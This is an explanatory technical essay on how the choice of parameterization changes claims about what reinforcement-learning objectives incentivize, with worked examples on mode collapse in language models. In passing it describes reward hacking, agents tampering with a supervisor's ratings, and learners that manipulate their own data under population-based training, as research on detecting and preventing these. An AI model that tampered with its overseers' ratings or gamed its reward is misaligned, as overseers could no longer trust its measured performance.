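# How the choice of parameterization changes claims about what a training objective incentivizes

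## What it means to say that an objective incentivizes a behaviour

A training objective is the quantity that a machine-learning procedure is designed to maximize. Researchers who work on language models often say that an objective "incentivizes" a behaviour, such as long answers, a narrow range of answers, or reward hacking, which means gaining measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Many such claims hold under one way of writing the model, the reward or the outputs and fail under another. Each way of writing them is a representation, and a representation of the model alone is usually called a parameterization. Some changes of representation leave the objective unchanged, while others that look equally harmless replace it with a different one.

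The word "incentivizes" can also be confusing, because an incentive in the technical sense doesn't require a model to have goals. It is a relation between an objective and a behaviour, sometimes with a training procedure as a third term. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a dispute in AI safety between people who expect powerful systems to pursue reward for its own sake and people who think reward merely "chisels" patterns of thinking into a system. Showing that an objective incentivizes a behaviour in the technical sense does not settle that dispute.

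### The parts of the training problem

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. An answer $y$ is therefore a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and its probability is a product:

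$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers, given a prompt.

The network does not output probabilities directly. It gives each option $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

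Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In a real model the options are tokens, but in small worked examples each option can stand for a whole answer.

Reinforcement learning adds a reward $r(x, y)$, a number for each finished answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the number usually comes from a second model trained on human preferences, and that one prompt with one answer makes up a complete episode. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer instead. The training procedure samples answers, scores them and adjusts the network so that well-rewarded answers become more probable. Its simplest objective is the expected reward, averaged over the training prompts:

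$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Developers seldom maximize this alone, because they start from a capable model and do not want to wreck it. They keep a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalize departure from it. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence, an asymmetric measure, in nats, of how much one distribution differs from another:

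$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree. Put together, these pieces give the KL-penalized objective:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The regularization strength $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. According to Lambert, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point but gives the optimizer less freedom to increase reward.

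An optimum is a policy that maximizes the objective. Training takes many small steps rather than jumping straight to an optimum. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the objective increases fastest from the current parameters. The update direction is the direction in which the policy itself changes in one such step.

### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses these rewards to illustrate how training can stall. Suppose also that the current policy gives A 5% of the time, B 70% and C 25%, so the expected reward is 0.705. We leave out the KL penalty for now. Does the objective incentivize A?

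On the optimum reading, "the objective incentivizes X" means that X is common at the optimum. Here the best policy answers A every time, so the objective incentivizes answering A in this sense.

On the update reading, an objective incentivizes X if the next training step raises the probability of X. Mei and colleagues give the slope of expected reward with respect to each logit as $\pi_i (r_i - J)$, which is the option's probability times its reward in excess of the average. The slope is +0.015 for A, +0.137 for B and −0.151 for C. A's logit rises, but B's rises nine times as much, and the three probabilities must sum to one. After a step of size one, A's probability has fallen from 5% to 4.8%, so on this reading the objective does not incentivize A.

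On the ranking reading, an objective incentivizes X if it ranks policies with more X above policies with less. Applying this to A requires choosing where A's extra probability comes from. One option is to take it from all three answers in proportion to their current probabilities, which amounts to mixing a little "always A" into the policy. Expected reward then rises at a rate of 1.0 − 0.705, so the objective incentivizes A. Without that stipulation, the reading can give almost any verdict. For example, a policy with 20% A and 80% C has four times as much A as the current one, but an expected reward of only 0.28.

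| Answer | Reward | Now | After one step on the logits | At the optimum | Mixing in more of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5% | 4.8% | 100% | raises expected reward |
| B | 0.9 | 70% | 75.1% | 0% | raises expected reward |
| C | 0.1 | 25% | 20.1% | 0% | lowers expected reward |

Each pair of readings differs somewhere in this table. The optimum and update readings differ on both A and B, while the ranking reading matches the optimum reading on A and the update reading on B. All three agree only on C.

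Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent on the logits eventually reaches the best answer, here A, from any start, and that after some point A's probability can only rise. With these rewards, that point has arrived once A is four times as probable as C. They also prove that the shortfall in reward shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of steps, and that the constant of proportionality is larger the lower A's probability falls during training. A training run that stops early can therefore end with B dominant, and someone who looks at the finished model may reasonably conclude that the objective favoured B.

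A KL penalty also complicates reading "incentivizes" as a claim about the optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves that when the current policy is the reference model, the optimum is that policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. The optimum gives A a probability of 91% at $\beta = 0.02$ but 16% at $\beta = 0.1$, where B gets 84%. Whether A is common at the optimum therefore depends on $\beta$, even though the rewards are the same.

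Each reading appears in the research literature. *Agent Incentives* (2021) takes the optimum reading and uses causal diagrams to determine whether an optimal policy would depend on a sensitive attribute or seek to influence some variable. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish "convergence incentives", which concern the policy an algorithm ends up with, from "update incentives", which concern the direction of each step. A convergence incentive is close to the optimum reading, but it is a property of the algorithm and matches that reading only if the algorithm reaches the optimum.

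Uesato and colleagues' own results show why the separation matters. They study agents that can tamper with a supervisor's ratings, such as by pressing a button that adds points. Their remedy is to sample two actions independently, carry out one and ask for a rating of the other, so that any bonus from tampering cancels out of the average update. They prove that the expected update then never lowers true approval when the policy is parameterized as an adjustable mixture of two fixed strategies. For convergence, they need a parameterization in which expected return is a concave function of the parameters, and they say that practical cases lack this property. The guarantee is therefore about updates, and it is proved for a specific parameterization.

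The ranking reading is closest to the definition in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), where an incentive for a behaviour is "present" to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is "revealed" to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" by one that actually does. In one of the paper's tests, a learner predicts two random quantities whose best prediction is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them reduces the variance of the other, which reduces the learner's future errors, so an incentive to manipulate the data is present. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not pursue it. When the experimenters added population-based training, which repeatedly overwrites the worst 20% of a group of learners with copies of the best 20%, the learners often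 started to manipulate the data. The performance measure was the same in both cases, so an incentive in the ranking sense is a poor guide to what a given procedure will do.

Zheng (2026) observes in *RL2ML* that work on language models trained on right-or-wrong feedback often conflates the objective that training optimizes on average with the geometry of the updates. These correspond to the optimum and update readings, respectively.

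### Changing the coordinates and changing the objective

A change of coordinates describes the same policies with different parameters and leaves the objective's value at each policy unchanged. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) formalizes this. If $\theta$ denotes the old parameters and $\psi = \varphi(\theta)$ the new ones, where $\varphi$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, then the objective $J(\theta)$ becomes $\hat J(\psi) = J(\varphi^{-1}(\psi))$. A change of objective, by contrast, gives some policies a different value or ranking, even if it looks like a change of notation.

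A change of coordinates cannot move the optimum. If $\theta^*$ is an optimum, then for every $\psi$

$$\hat J(\varphi(\theta^*)) = J(\theta^*) \;\ge\; J(\varphi^{-1}(\psi)) = \hat J(\psi),$$

so $\varphi(\theta^*)$ is an optimum in the new coordinates, and it denotes the same policy. The same substitution shows that no pair of policies changes order. The optimum and ranking readings are therefore invariant under every change of coordinates.

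The proof concerns global optima over the whole set of policies, and it doesn't need a one-to-one map. Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, point out that the parameterization only has to cover the set. They also show that little carries over for other stationary points, where the gradient gives no direction to move. If each probability is written as a square, $\pi_i = y_i^2$, the slope of expected reward with respect to $y_i$ is $2 y_i r_i$, which is zero at $y_i = 0$ whatever the reward. The policy "always B" is then a stationary point even though A has a higher reward, but it is not stationary when the probabilities themselves are the parameters. Levin and colleagues prove that this parameterization can create such false stationary points only where some $y_i$ is zero, and that second derivatives can be used to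 find a direction of improvement.

Logits have similar caveats. Adding a constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one logit is fixed at zero to make the correspondence one-to-one. No finite logits give a probability of exactly zero, so training can approach "always A" but never reach it. The KL penalty removes this second problem, because its optimum gives some probability to every answer to which the reference model gives some. A larger problem is that a real network uses the same weights for all prompts and may be unable to express every policy. Replacing it with another network can also change which policies are available.

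The update direction, however, depends on the parameterization. Plain gradient ascent moves in the direction that gains the most per unit of distance, and it measures distance in whatever coordinates it uses. Let $M$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of $\theta$ with respect to $\psi$. Ascent in $\theta$ moves $\theta$ along $\nabla J$. Ascent in $\psi$ moves $\psi$ along $M^\top \nabla J$, which moves $\theta$ along $M M^\top \nabla J$. Both updates raise the objective if the step is small enough, but in general they move $\theta$ in different directions.

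In the example, the slope of expected reward with respect to each answer's probability is that answer's reward. Subtracting the mean of the three rewards keeps the probabilities summing to one and gives a direction of +0.33 for A, +0.23 for B and −0.57 for C. A step of size 0.1 in this direction raises A's probability from 5% to 8.3%. With the same objective and starting policy, a step in logits lowers it.

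Kristiadi and colleagues trace discrepancies of this kind to a measure of distance that is used implicitly. They show that if this measure is transformed along with the coordinates, gradient descent follows the same path in the limit of small steps. The natural gradient has such a measure built in, and *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) describes its idealized path as invariant. Kristiadi and colleagues also give a numerical example outside reinforcement learning. They trained a network, computed a standard score for comparing models, then rewrote the weights as lengths and directions and naively computed the score again. The total changed from −212.7 to −227.1, although the part that came from the loss stayed at −143.4.

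The field's vocabulary does not distinguish the two kinds of change. Theorists of very wide networks speak of the "standard" and the "NTK" parametrization, which suggests two ways of writing one model. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that the two differ in architecture, hyperparameters and prior assumptions. Quantities computed from them do not all agree, as they would if one were merely a rewriting of the other.

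### Which choices are which

The choice between logits and probabilities is a change of coordinates, apart from the edge cases above.

Multiplying both the reward and $\beta$ by the same positive constant only changes the units. Scoring answers out of 100 with $\beta = 10$ is the same problem as scoring them out of 1 with $\beta = 0.1$. Every value of the objective is 100 times larger, but the rankings don't change, and neither does the optimum, which depends only on $r/\beta$. The gradient grows but keeps its direction, so a smaller step size compensates. Changing $\beta$ alone changes the problem. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) stresses that the regularization strength is part of the learning objective. Its guarantees improve with a stronger penalty, but a stronger penalty also pulls the optimum towards the reference policy and can eventually make the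 learning problem trivial.

Several other choices look like details of bookkeeping and change the objective:

- The direction of the KL divergence. Take a policy that moves all of C's 25% to B. The penalty in the formula above, the reverse KL, averages the log-ratio over the trained policy's own answers and charges 0.29 nats. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and charges an infinite amount, because the reference still produces C.
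- A nonlinear transform of the reward. Lower B's reward from 0.9 to 0.2 and the order of the three answers is intact, as is the unpenalized optimum. But "always B", which used to beat an even split between A and C by 0.9 to 0.55, now loses by 0.2 to 0.55.
- Length normalization. If A runs to 400 tokens and B to 200, dividing each reward by length makes B the better answer.

A monotone transform of the pass rate, which is the probability that one sampled answer is correct, falls between the categories. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms amount to maximizing different increasing functions of the pass rate. One of these algorithms is GRPO, which scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. With a single prompt, all of these functions rank policies identically. With many prompts,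 they make different trade-offs between prompts, but if a model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, doing so maximizes all of them. Davis and Recht add that the choice of function may affect training dynamics even in that case.

### A test for incentive claims

A usable incentive claim specifies the behaviour, the objective, the sense in which the objective incentivizes the behaviour, and the changes of representation under which the claim should still hold. Researchers can then make those changes and check whether it does.

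Measurement theorists have long applied the same requirement to empirical hypotheses. *Measurement, empirical meaningfulness, and three-valued logic* considers the hypothesis that whoever has the lower ratio of a certain score to age also has the lower IQ. One subject scores 3 at age 7, another scores 7 at age 12, and the first subject's IQ is at least as high. Their ratios are 0.43 and 0.58, so the pair refutes the hypothesis. But if the score carries information only about order, the 3 could equally well be written as a 6, which raises the first ratio to 0.86 and removes the refutation. A hypothesis like this has no settled truth value until someone fixes the scale.

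*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) defines invariance relative to what is computed from the reward, such as the set of optimal policies or the expected return of each policy. A transformation can preserve one of these and change another, as lowering the reward for B did. We therefore need to specify what we mean by "incentivizes" before asking which transformations leave a claim about incentives true.

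*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds that the pressure towards mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on few of the good outputs available to it, "originates from the expected-return objective itself". Suppose A and B earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. On the optimum reading, the claim fails for this case because every split between A and B earns the maximum. On the update reading, the result depends on the coordinates. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits cuts A's share of the correct answers from 25% to 23.5%, while a step of size 0.1 on the probabilities raises it to 26.9%. With tied rewards, the pressure therefore comes from the objective and the coordinates together, though the practical worry may be well founded because language models train through logits.

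The same work's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. The expected value of this quantity is the sum of the rewards for any policy that gives every outcome some probability. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, it is 2.0 for every such policy, so the objective incentivizes nothing on the optimum and ranking readings. But an update that treats the probability in the denominator as a fixed number still has a definite direction. Applied to the logits, it stops changing them when the outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, in proportion to their rewards.

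## Logits and probabilities

The choice between logits and probabilities changes the path training takes towards the optimum, but not the optimum itself. This matters especially for mode collapse, because several recent explanations of it depend on language models being trained through logits.

### Three updates for one objective

Take a single prompt with no KL penalty. Answer $i$ has probability $p_i$ and reward $r_i$, and the expected reward is $J = \sum_i p_i r_i$. Raising one logit raises that answer's probability and lowers all the others:

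$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_i} = p_k\big(\mathbf{1}[i=k] - p_i\big)$$

Multiplying by $r_k$ and summing over $k$ gives the slope of expected reward with respect to each logit:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i r_i - p_i J = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The term in brackets is the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward. The factor $p_i$ in front of it comes from the softmax function, and because of it a rare answer's logit hardly moves, however good the answer is.

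Gradient ascent on the probabilities moves each probability by the answer's reward minus the unweighted mean of the rewards, with no factor of $p_i$. Natural gradient ascent, derived below, moves each logit by $r_i - J$, which is the plain logit update without the factor $p_i$.

Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, a good answer 49% and the best answer 1%, with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. The expected reward is 0.451.

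| Update | Wrong answer | Good answer | Best answer | Change in log-ratio, best to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1.00% | – |
| Logits, step of 1 | 39.1% | 59.9% | 0.99% | −0.21 |
| Probabilities, step of 0.1 | 43.7% | 51.7% | 4.67% | +1.49 |
| Natural gradient, step of 1 | 28.9% | 69.6% | 1.57% | +0.10 |

The rows can be compared by sign but not by step size. On logits, the good answer's slope is 0.220 and the best answer's is 0.005, so the best answer becomes less likely relative to the good one at any step size. Its own probability rises very slightly if the step is tiny, because the wrong answer loses probability. Under the natural gradient, the log-ratio of the best answer to the good one rises by the difference in their rewards, 0.1. All three procedures have the same optimum, which is to give the best answer every time.

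The disagreement can last a long time. On the logit path, followed in small steps, the best answer's probability falls to about 0.03% after roughly 9,000 units of training time, where one unit is a step of size one. It starts to recover only when the wrong answer is almost gone, and it overtakes the good answer after about 35,000 units. The natural gradient path has a closed form, $p_i(t) \propto p_i(0)\,e^{t r_i}$. On this path, the best answer's probability never falls, and it overtakes the good answer at $t = \ln 49 / 0.1 \approx 39$.

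*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the optimal answer is not rare at the start. The paper studies REINFORCE, which is gradient ascent on expected reward and the basis of GRPO, with exact gradients and a separate logit for every answer. It measures a model's coverage by the average number of samples needed to produce an optimal answer, which is at most six for the starting model in its construction. Yet REINFORCE takes a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward, because the optimal answer becomes exponentially rare during training. Expected reward rises throughout, so the reward curve would show a plateau but not its cause.

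A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much, and in the construction a weak penalty has a noticeable effect only after coverage is lost. A strong penalty does work if its reference model is repeatedly reset to the latest policy. If training solves each stage exactly, the policy after stage $t$ is $\pi_t \propto \pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{t \eta r}$, where $\eta$ is the inverse of the penalty's weight, and this policy lies on the natural gradient path. Huang and colleagues prove that, if logits and rewards are linear in fixed features, a simplified version of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm from which GRPO descends) with such resets needs only polynomially many steps.

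They describe the failure as "intrinsic to the RL objective" and attribute it to nonconcavity, since expected reward as a function of the logits has flat regions far from the optimum. They argue that the logits cannot be the cause because the pretraining loss is well-behaved in the same logits. But expected reward is linear in the probabilities, and therefore concave, so the flat regions result from combining this objective with the logit parameterization.

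*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) starts from a similar observation and replaces the original objective with losses that are convex in the logits. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards the previous policy, the optimal logits are the old logits plus the advantage divided by $\beta$, and the method trains the network to match them. A sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum, but the new losses may rank other policies differently from the original objective. One version uses the squared error between logits, which assigns different losses to two sets of logits that differ only by a constant, even though they define the same policy.

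### Where the natural gradient comes from

Plain gradient ascent measures distance between parameters, while the natural gradient measures it between policies. For a small change $dp$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{dp_i^2}{p_i}$$

The sum is the squared length of the change in the Fisher metric. Adding one percentage point to an answer at 1% contributes 49 times as much to this sum as adding it to an answer at 49%. The two changes are equally large in ordinary distance between probability vectors, which is why plain ascent on probabilities raised the best answer's probability so quickly. Ordinary distance between logits instead overstates changes to rare answers. Moving any logit by one unit counts as the same distance, even though moving a rare answer's logit barely changes the policy, so the steepest direction concentrates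 on common answers.

We can find the steepest direction in the Fisher metric by writing each change in probability as a proportion, $\delta_i = dp_i / p_i$. The gain in expected reward is $\sum_i p_i \delta_i (r_i - J)$ and the squared distance is $\sum_i p_i \delta_i^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain for a fixed distance is largest when $\delta_i$ is a positive multiple of the answer's advantage, $r_i - J$. The matching update adds that same multiple of $r_i - J$ to each logit.

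No coordinates entered that argument, so the answer cannot depend on them. The same point can be made with matrices. The Fisher matrix in parameters $\theta$ is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)^\top\big]$$

and the natural gradient is $F^{-1}\nabla J$. If $M$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $\theta$ with respect to new parameters $\psi$, the Fisher matrix in $\psi$ is $M^\top F M$. A natural gradient step in $\psi$ then moves $\theta$ along

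$$M\,(M^\top F M)^{-1} M^\top \nabla J = F^{-1}\nabla J$$

The factors of $M$ cancel, whereas in plain gradient ascent they leave $M M^\top$ behind.

The cancellation is exact only for infinitesimal steps. A finite step follows a straight line in the chosen parameters, and a line that is straight in logits is curved in probabilities. In the example, a natural gradient step of size one in logits raises the log-ratio of best to good by 0.100. The same step taken in probabilities adds $p_i(r_i - J)$ to each probability and raises the log-ratio by 0.067. With a step of size 0.1, the increases are 0.0100 and 0.0095. A step of size three in probabilities would make the wrong answer's probability negative.

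The missing factor of $p_i$ also affects how fast a confident model learns. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen et al., 2026) derives how much one plain logit step changes the probability of the sampled token. If the model gives that token a probability of $1 - \epsilon$, the change scales with $\epsilon^2$. If $N$ tokens share the probability equally, it scales with $\frac{1}{N}(1 - \frac{1}{N})$. The change is therefore about 1,900 times smaller when the sampled token has a probability of 99% than when four tokens share the probability equally.

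For this reason, they fine-tune on several solutions to each problem before reinforcement learning. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct, by 2.3 to 6.6 percentage points over reinforcement learning alone on six mathematics benchmarks. The extra training data may account for some of the gain.

### When two answers are equally good

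If the good answer also has a reward of 1, it ties with the best answer. As in the earlier example with tied rewards, any split of probability between the two is optimal as long as the wrong answer has probability zero.

With gradient ascent on the logits, the log-ratio of the rare correct answer to the common one falls at a rate of $(0.49 - 0.01) \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.24$ per unit of training time. The natural gradient keeps the common answer 49 times as likely as the rare one, because the two answers have equal advantages. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the probabilities reduces that factor to about 12.

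How far does the gap widen on logits? Under the plain logit update with small steps,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,e^{-z_i} = -\frac{r_i - J}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which is the same for any two answers with equal rewards. The difference $e^{-z_i} - e^{-z_j}$ between them therefore stays constant throughout training. As the wrong answer fades, the common answer's logit grows without limit, and the constant difference then stops the rare answer's logit from growing with it. By the time the wrong answer is down to 1%, the ratio between the two correct answers has gone from 49 to 1 to about 480 to 1. At 0.01% wrong it is about 4,800 to 1. Complete collapse is the limit, but the ratio grows only as the square root of training time.

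Measuring in percentage points can make a policy look more biased than it is. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies a "reinforcement bias" in training with a KL penalty, in which a correct answer gains probability in proportion to its probability under the starting model. Suppose two correct answers start at 20% and 60%, and wrong answers make up the remaining 20%. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum raises the correct answers to 22.9% and 68.7%. The more common answer gains three times as many percentage points, but it is still exactly three times as likely as the other, because proportional gains preserve ratios. The policy as a whole has become more concentrated because probability has moved from wrong answers to correct ones.

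### From a table of logits to a language model

These results assume a separate logit for each answer, exact gradients, and a plain or natural gradient step. Language-model training meets none of these assumptions.

*Shared weights.* A network uses the same weights for every answer, so reinforcing one answer changes others. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives the general rule for an update computed from $G$ sampled answers with advantages $A_j$:

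$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y_i \mid x) = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j\, \langle g_i, g_j \rangle$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability with respect to the weights, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two answers' probabilities depend on the weights in similar ways. Updates that penalize wrong answers can lower the probability of every sampled answer, including the correct ones.

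This can weaken or reverse the tabular result. In the three-answer example, suppose the logits of the good and best answers have gradients of equal length with correlation $c$, and the wrong answer's logit is unconnected to either. The log-ratio then falls by $0.21(1 - c)$ per unit step. If the best answer's logit is instead twice as sensitive to the weights and the correlation is 0.75, the log-ratio rises by 0.12. A rare answer that shares most of its reasoning with a common one could therefore do better than it does in the tabular case.

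Most training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's averaged gradient by a running measure of that gradient's typical size. This is another choice of distance, defined on the individual weights rather than on the policy. If Adam acted directly on the three logits, its first step would move each of them by the same amount, down for the wrong answer and up for the other two, so the log-ratio of best to good would not change.

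Optimizer settings can affect results even when the objective stays fixed. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) raised the coefficient that controls how long AdamW averages past gradients. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, mean validation accuracy rose by nearly two percentage points.

*Sampling noise.* Training estimates the gradient from a small number of samples. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from about 85% of batches of 16, and nothing reinforces it directly in those batches. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) isolates this effect by training a policy with GRPO on three equally correct tokens. If the tokens started with exactly equal probabilities, exact gradients would keep them equal. With sampling, the policy collapsed even when the starting probabilities were nearly uniform,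 while the total probability of a correct token stayed high. One token gained a lead by chance, the logit update enlarged that lead, and the other tokens became too rare to be sampled and recover.

The natural gradient is still subject to sampling noise. Wang and colleagues show that its sampled version divides each observed reward by the probability of the answer that received it. This estimate is correct on average, but the answer with 1% probability gets no update in most batches and a very large one in the rest. The natural gradient therefore preserves the ratio between two good answers on average, but any particular run can change it.

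### Is the objective to blame for mode collapse?

The paper *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that collapse follows from maximizing expected reward, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularization or optimization algorithm. (A different line of work blames the direction of the KL penalty.) Its central theorem gives the rate at which two answers' log-ratio changes:

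$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i (r_i - J) - p_j (r_j - J)$$

The equation is correct, and its proof assumes gradient ascent on softmax logits, but it does not follow that the optimization algorithm is irrelevant. Natural gradient ascent optimizes the same objective, and under it the right-hand side is $r_i - r_j$. This is zero for equally good answers, so their log-ratio does not drift, and that drift is the most worrying part of the argument. The paper's abstract describes this second law when it says that the log-ratio "evolves linearly in their reward difference".

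The paper also says that the answer with the largest initial value of $p_i(r_i - J)$ wins irreversibly. The three-answer example contradicts this. The initial value is 0.220 for the good answer and 0.005 for the best answer, but the best answer eventually wins, as the convergence theorem of Mei and colleagues implies. The equation also no longer holds with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, since either one changes the objective and adds a term to the gradient.

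The argument is stronger when rewards differ. If one answer gets a reward of 1 and another gets 0.999, the optimal policy gives the first answer every time. Changing coordinates doesn't alter that, so a developer who wants both answers needs a different objective.

The proposed remedy, called inverse probability scaling, supplies one. With each reward divided by its answer's probability, as described earlier, the logit update is

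$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

The first term matches the natural gradient. The second pulls down any answer whose share of the probability exceeds its share of the total reward. Together, the two terms are exactly the gradient of $\sum_k r_k \log p_k$ with respect to the logits. For nonnegative rewards, that function has its maximum where probabilities are proportional to rewards, and the paper's convergence proof uses a rescaled form of it. Inverse probability scaling therefore changes the objective. With rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, it leads to 47% good answers and 53% best ones, for an expected reward of 0.953 instead of 1.

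The method works well in the paper's experiments. The main language-model test uses HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, such as finding every causal graph consistent with some observations. The experimenters trained Gemma-3 4B with ordinary GRPO and with a version that divides each reward by the answer's frequency in its group of samples. They then measured what share of the valid solutions each model produced.

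| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The method also did better in drug discovery. With a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, it found 7,371 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.8, while REINVENT, an established method, found 5,695. But estimating frequencies from small groups is a weakness. On the causal-graph task, the share of solutions ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the minimum set for the estimated frequencies, with no steady trend.

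These results support the remedy much more than the diagnosis. Inverse probability scaling both removes the factor $p_i$ and replaces the objective, and the experiments don't separate the two changes. That would require a run that keeps expected reward as the objective and removes only the factor, as the natural gradient does.

### Is the update equation to blame?

In an earlier account from 2023, AI safety researchers attributed the fault to how training computes the advantage. In a one-step problem, the usual advantage is the reward minus a running estimate of the average reward. Suppose a model completes a sentence with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for a reward of 0.5, and the estimate always equals the previous reward. Every "wedding" that follows a "party" then has an advantage of 0.5, and every "party" that follows a "wedding" has an advantage of −0.5. The gap between the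 logits grows forever, although training provides no new information about either reward.

The proposed replacement, the action-conditioned temporal difference (TD) error, subtracts an estimate of the reward for the sampled answer. TD learning is a standard way to learn such estimates. In the example, each answer's estimate equals its reward after one sample, so its updates stop. Each logit has then risen by exactly the answer's reward, so a model that began at 50% for each answer ends at 62% "wedding" and 38% "party".

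Critics objected that the constant learning rate causes the oscillation, as textbooks explain, and that the definition of the advantage is sound. They thought poor exploration was the likelier cause of collapse. One also argued that a system that has correctly identified the best option should nearly always choose it. The proposers replied that their method converges even with a constant learning rate, and that they see reward as something that shapes a model's thinking, not as a statement of what is best.

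The exact updates support the critics on oscillation. All three procedures in the first table use the true rewards instead of a running estimate, so nothing oscillates, yet they still converge on a single answer when one answer is best. The proposers are right that logits grow without limit, but this happens because no finite logits maximize expected reward.

In the tabular case, the proposed remedy, the action-conditioned TD error, changes the objective as well as correcting an estimate. Its end point multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales. The natural gradient path reaches the same policy at $t = 1$, and this policy is the optimum of the standard KL-penalized objective with $\beta = 1$.

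The proposers tested the new method on a three-layer transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. When trained with PPO, the model quickly settled on alternating between cooperation and defection. With the new method, it kept playing a mixture of moves, but the results varied across ten trials and converged very slowly, possibly towards random play. One of the proposers later came to think that reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than the proposal had assumed.

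### How an update changes entropy

Researchers often track diversity through entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when the policy always gives the same output and highest when all outputs are equally likely. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* derives the rate at which any update changes it:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\log \pi,\ \frac{d}{dt}\log \pi\right)$$

Entropy falls when the update favours outputs that are already likely, meaning that the covariance between an output's log-probability and the change in its logit is positive. In this covariance, the logit change can be written as $p_i(r_i - J)$ for plain gradient ascent on the logits and as $r_i - J$ for the natural gradient, where $r_i$ is the output's reward and $J$ is the expected reward. The two updates can move entropy in opposite directions. For example, if three answers have probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%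 and rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1, plain logit ascent lowers entropy at a rate of 0.023 nats per unit of training time, while the natural gradient raises it at a rate of 0.015. On the update reading, whether this objective "incentivizes" lower entropy therefore depends on the geometry used to define the gradient.

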